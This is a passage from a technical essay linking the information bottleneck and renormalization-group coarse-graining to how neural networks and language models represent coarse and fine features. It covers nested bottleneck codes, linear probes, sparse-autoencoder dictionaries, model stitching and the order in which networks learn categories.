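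Features with correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.03 therefore enter at β of about 1.2, 11 and 1,100. The table gives the bits stored, followed by the bits they provide about the target.

| β | r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.63 → 1.12 | absent | absent |
| 100 | 4.36 → 1.19 | 1.65 → 0.06 | absent |
| 2,000 | 6.53 → 1.20 | 3.81 → 0.07 | 0.42 → 0.0003 |

The code keeps all its features as β rises. The extra storage makes the early features more precise and adds weaker ones, with quickly diminishing returns. Raising β from 100 to 2,000 adds more than four bits of storage but less than 0.02 bits of information about the target.

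Kline and Palmer also prove that these codes nest. Compressing an optimal code a second time gives another optimal code, with

β = β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂ − 1).

For example, compressing the code for β = 2,000 again with β₂ ≈ 105 gives the code for β = 100, so everything the smaller learner stores can be computed from what the larger one stores. The quantity β/(β − 1) multiplies across successive compressions, as the scale factor b does in RG, although the bottleneck doesn't involve length. This is the clearest support for the idea that a learner keeps its coarse variables as it grows, but it assumes Gaussian variables and a fixed target.

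### What β leaves out

In the bottleneck, β sets the penalty on stored information, but there is no penalty on computing time. This makes little difference for the Gaussian features, since each one is a single weighted sum of the inputs. It can matter a great deal in other problems, such as chess. A chess position contains all the information about the result under perfect play, but extracting it takes a search that nobody can complete. Players with limited time count the pieces on each side instead. A player with unlimited time could store the result itself and would not need the piece count.

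More computing power can therefore make a coarse variable obsolete even when the goal stays the same. This is less likely for the block magnetization of a magnet, because the finer details of a block share almost no information with distant regions, leaving little for extra computing to extract. The Gaussian result describes a learner that gains storage, so it does not settle what a learner does with extra computing time.

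### The same information in other coordinates

Mutual information does not depend on coordinates. Kline and Palmer point out that applying any invertible matrix to an optimal Gaussian code, noise included, gives another optimal code. A learner that keeps temperature and humidity could store them separately, as their sum and difference, or spread over a thousand units with many other quantities. Anyone who knew the matrix could undo the mixing.

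The difference can be much greater, as in the critical Ising model. Physicists can treat the square lattice as a chain of spins that changes from one row to the next, then replace the spins with fermions, particles of the same type as electrons. The fermion at a site combines the spin there with an operation that flips every spin to its left. When two neighbouring fermions are multiplied, nearly all of these flips cancel, so the energy involves only neighbours in both descriptions. A single spin, however, is a product of fermion terms at its own site and every site to its left.

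This is why the smoothing step that Greenspan and colleagues describe, a weighted average of neighbouring fermions, is non-local for the spins. It changes a spin through every factor in that long product, although the large-scale behaviour is the same either way.

A learner that uses block spins and one that uses smoothed fermions could both correctly predict how the heat capacity behaves near the transition, but neither's coarse variables would be simple in terms of the other's. The block magnetization, the most relevant quantity for the first learner, is not local in the second learner's variables. RG does not require a more capable learner to keep the description that people find natural, even when it keeps all of the large-scale physics.

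### Goals that depend on fine detail

RG takes the distant part of a system as its target, and other targets make other variables relevant. A learner that forecasts the weather can ignore the angle between the two bonds of a water molecule, but one that designs drug molecules may need that angle because it affects how water packs around a protein.

Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the forecaster's target and 0.03 with the designer's, and a second feature has the reverse. By the Gaussian formula, at β = 100 each learner stores only the feature strongly correlated with its target, and above about 1,100 each stores both. Greater capacity therefore makes the two learners more alike, but only because the weak correlations are not exactly zero.

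If they are zero, the learners never come to share anything. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) uses an input made of two independent variables, with a different target for each. The most compact code for one target contains nothing about the other, so a learner that switches targets cannot refine its old code and has to start again. Kline and Palmer find a similar dependence in RG, where the choice of target for their Gaussian field determines which patterns survive coarse-graining. These patterns need not be waves, so a coarse description need not be a long-wavelength one.

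A learner would thus drop its weather variables if it stopped needing forecasts, but not merely because it became more capable. A language model has an unusually broad target, the next word in text on every subject. That text includes weather reports and chemistry papers, so the model has a use for variables that describe either one.

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) directly tested how changing the goal affects image networks. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, but sorted the photographs into 2 to 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. With as few as eight classes, the networks' representations matched recordings from human and monkey visual cortex at least as well as the 1,000-class network's did.

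The coarsely trained networks were not blurred versions of the finely trained one. Mehta and Bonner could not reproduce the coarsely trained networks' match to the brain by keeping only the strongest directions of the 1,000-class representation. They had derived some of the broad classes from a 1,000-class network, so that network contained the coarse distinctions, but training on finer classes had produced a geometry that was not organised around them.

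### Sufficient is not the same as represented

Discussions of abstraction often conflate the claim that a coarse variable suffices for a prediction with the claim that a learner will represent that variable, meaning compute it somewhere and use it. The physics of decoupling supports only the first claim.

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) gives the standard definition of sufficiency, under which a summary S(X) of data X is sufficient for a target Y if I(S(X);Y) = I(X;Y). The raw data are also sufficient, as is any reversible scrambling of them. A learner could keep only a sufficient summary without losing accuracy, but there may be no reason for it to discard the rest.

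A limit on storage narrows the choice of what a learner keeps, because the shortest sufficient code contains nothing superfluous. The limit does not determine the form in which the learner stores that information. The velocities of a gas's molecules determine its temperature, so a learner that stored every velocity would have all the information about temperature even if it never calculated the temperature.

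To find out what a network represents, researchers often fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values that predicts some variable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a probe can succeed when the network does not organise its values around that variable. The paper proposes three stricter tests:

- The variables should account for a large share of the variation in the internal values.
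- The strongest directions of variation should be linear functions of the variables.
- A probe fitted under one set of conditions should keep working under another.

If a network fails these tests, it does not have a linear model of the variables, but passing them does not prove that it has one. A network that encodes a variable accurately, but along a curve, would also fail.

Changing a network's internal values gives better evidence, because it tests whether the network uses them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear maps could recover relations between broader and narrower categories in four language models and five subject areas. Pushing the models' internal values along the recovered directions changed which words they predicted next. These models therefore represent and use at least some coarse categories. The result does not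 show that they represent every variable sufficient for their predictions.

### Larger dictionaries

If learners keep their coarse variables, the features of a small model should reappear in a large one. Sparse autoencoders offer an indirect test. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which convert a text into a list of a few thousand numbers. Most coarse features persisted as the dictionary grew, although the splitting of the "scientist" feature into individual scientists suggests that they would disappear. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger ones.

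Their explanation assumes that a model builds each representation from a few items on a fixed list of "atomic" features. Someone with a tiny vocabulary might use one word for a tree beside a pavement. They would then need that word plus another for "no pavement" to describe a tree in a field, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better. Peng and colleagues prove that growing dictionaries recover the most common atomic features first. But if the frequency of features falls as the inverse square of their rank, the theorem guarantees recovering only a number of features proportional to the square root of the dictionary's size, far fewer than the 70 per cent they measured.

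Some lost features also came back as the dictionary grew. The match for the prefix "a" got worse at first, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per text as the largest did. Some of the splitting in earlier studies may therefore come from limiting the number of active features too tightly.

The results also depend on the method of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared dictionaries that imitate a network's layers with a method that breaks up the network's weights. Dictionary features often had several matches in a larger dictionary. When the number of components in the weight-based method grew eightfold, only 2.7 per cent of them had several matches. However, these components also resembled one another little across versions, and a component with no match does not count as split.

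All of this concerns the resolution at which someone studies a fixed model. It shows that coarse and fine features can coexist in one network, but it doesn't show that a bigger network keeps the features of a smaller one.

### Larger models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, compared models of different sizes. They ran a text through the early layers of one model, translated the result with a matrix and a set of constants, and used the later layers of the other model to complete the prediction. The table shows how much higher the prediction error was than when the second model ran on its own.

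| Models (small and large) | Large model starts, small finishes | Small model starts, large finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 9% | 11% |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 8% | 39% |

A single matrix could translate the larger model's layers into most of what the smaller model needed, but the smaller model could not supply everything the larger one used. This is what we would expect if growth adds to existing features, and it is evidence against the larger model using coordinates unrelated to the smaller one's. However, the models in each pair came from the same family and were trained on the same data, which makes similar coordinates more likely.

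The overlap also varies with depth and with the measure used. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) matched dictionary features between the same two Gemma-2 models. On one measure of similarity, the best pair of middle layers scored 0.73 and early layers scored about 0.35, while randomly paired features mostly scored below 0.02. On a second measure, which compares the distances between features, the highest score was 0.22. We can't tell from either score whether the larger model had lost some of the smaller one's features or had only added many of its own.

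Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted neurons that respond to the same inputs in two independently trained models of similar size. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters, the number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons would therefore have 7 to 15 times as many shared ones, but the shared fraction would be only a seventh to a third as large. Untrained networks had hardly any shared neurons and showed no trend.

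The neurons that models of the same size had in common responded to more specific things as the models grew, including code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues suggest that larger networks can give more features a neuron of their own, but that the number of less important features, which share neurons in ways specific to each network, grows even faster. The study only compares models of the same size with each other, so it cannot show that a large model keeps a small model's neurons.

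Growth may also add features at the coarse end. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries of equal size on ten language models and measured how long each feature stays active as a text continues. Larger models had longer-lasting features, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between model size and median persistence. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) likewise found that larger models devote a smaller share of their representation to individual tokens and a larger share to combinations of neighbouring ones. If persistence is the right scale for text, these results complicate the view that a learner starts with the coarse variables and then fills in detail. A small model may lack the slowest variables because it does not have the capacity to track them over a long text.

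### Broad categories first

The order in which a network learns is a separate question from what it keeps, but it shows which variables the network relies on early in training. Image classifiers learn broad categories first. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained a standard network, ResNet-50, to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and checked how soon its answers fell into the right group among artefacts, animals and everything else. It reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy on these groups after 6 passes through the data, compared with 64 for random groups of the same sizes. The random groups control for the fact that choosing among three options is easier than choosing among a thousand.

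They also found that the early categories did not depend less on the fine detail of the images, so "animal" is coarse in a different sense from a blurred photograph.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a reason why broad categories might dominate in language. The tendency of two words to occur near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance on a tree of categories. The older method word2vec represents each word by a list of d numbers, which in effect record the d strongest patterns in these statistics. Nava and Wyart prove that, among the leading patterns that separate branches of a regular tree, those for broad branches are at least as strong as those for narrower ones.

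A tree of seven words illustrates this, with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. With the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to real text, the strongest pattern, at about 3.5, mainly reflects how general a word is. The pattern separating plants from animals has a strength of about 2.7, and the patterns separating flowers from trees and birds from fish have about 1.8 each. A learner with two numbers per word therefore records the word's generality and whether it belongs with plants or animals. A learner with four also records both finer distinctions, as the Gaussian bottleneck predicts. Nava and Wyart found this geometry in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word.

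Other studies of text found a similar order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that models learn broad distinctions, such as verbs against other words, before narrower ones such as tense. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a network trained on an artificial grammar first learned the most abstract patterns and applied them too widely. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) analyses a solvable model that learns features one at a time as data accumulate. Each feature appears abruptly, but together they produce a smooth power law without the fixed kernel that theories of kernel renormalization assume.

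The order reverses when "coarse" means "long-range". A network can learn "verb" before "past tense" and still learn to link neighbouring words before it can follow a paragraph. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a text-generating model with 165 million parameters became coherent over longer distances as training went on, which the paper compares to children learning words before sentences. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked features through the training of language models and found that some first responded to particular tokens or a single language and later became more general.

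A network that groups similar classes together early in training may not keep them grouped. In the image classifiers that Malashin and colleagues studied, the distances between classes became more like those in a dictionary's tree of categories until about the middle of training, then less like them. When a network trains until it makes no errors on its examples, its last layer approaches a state in which every class is equally far from every other, so a tabby cat is as far from a tiger as from a teapot. The network can still identify an animal, because "tabby cat" implies it, but its last layer no longer places animals close together.
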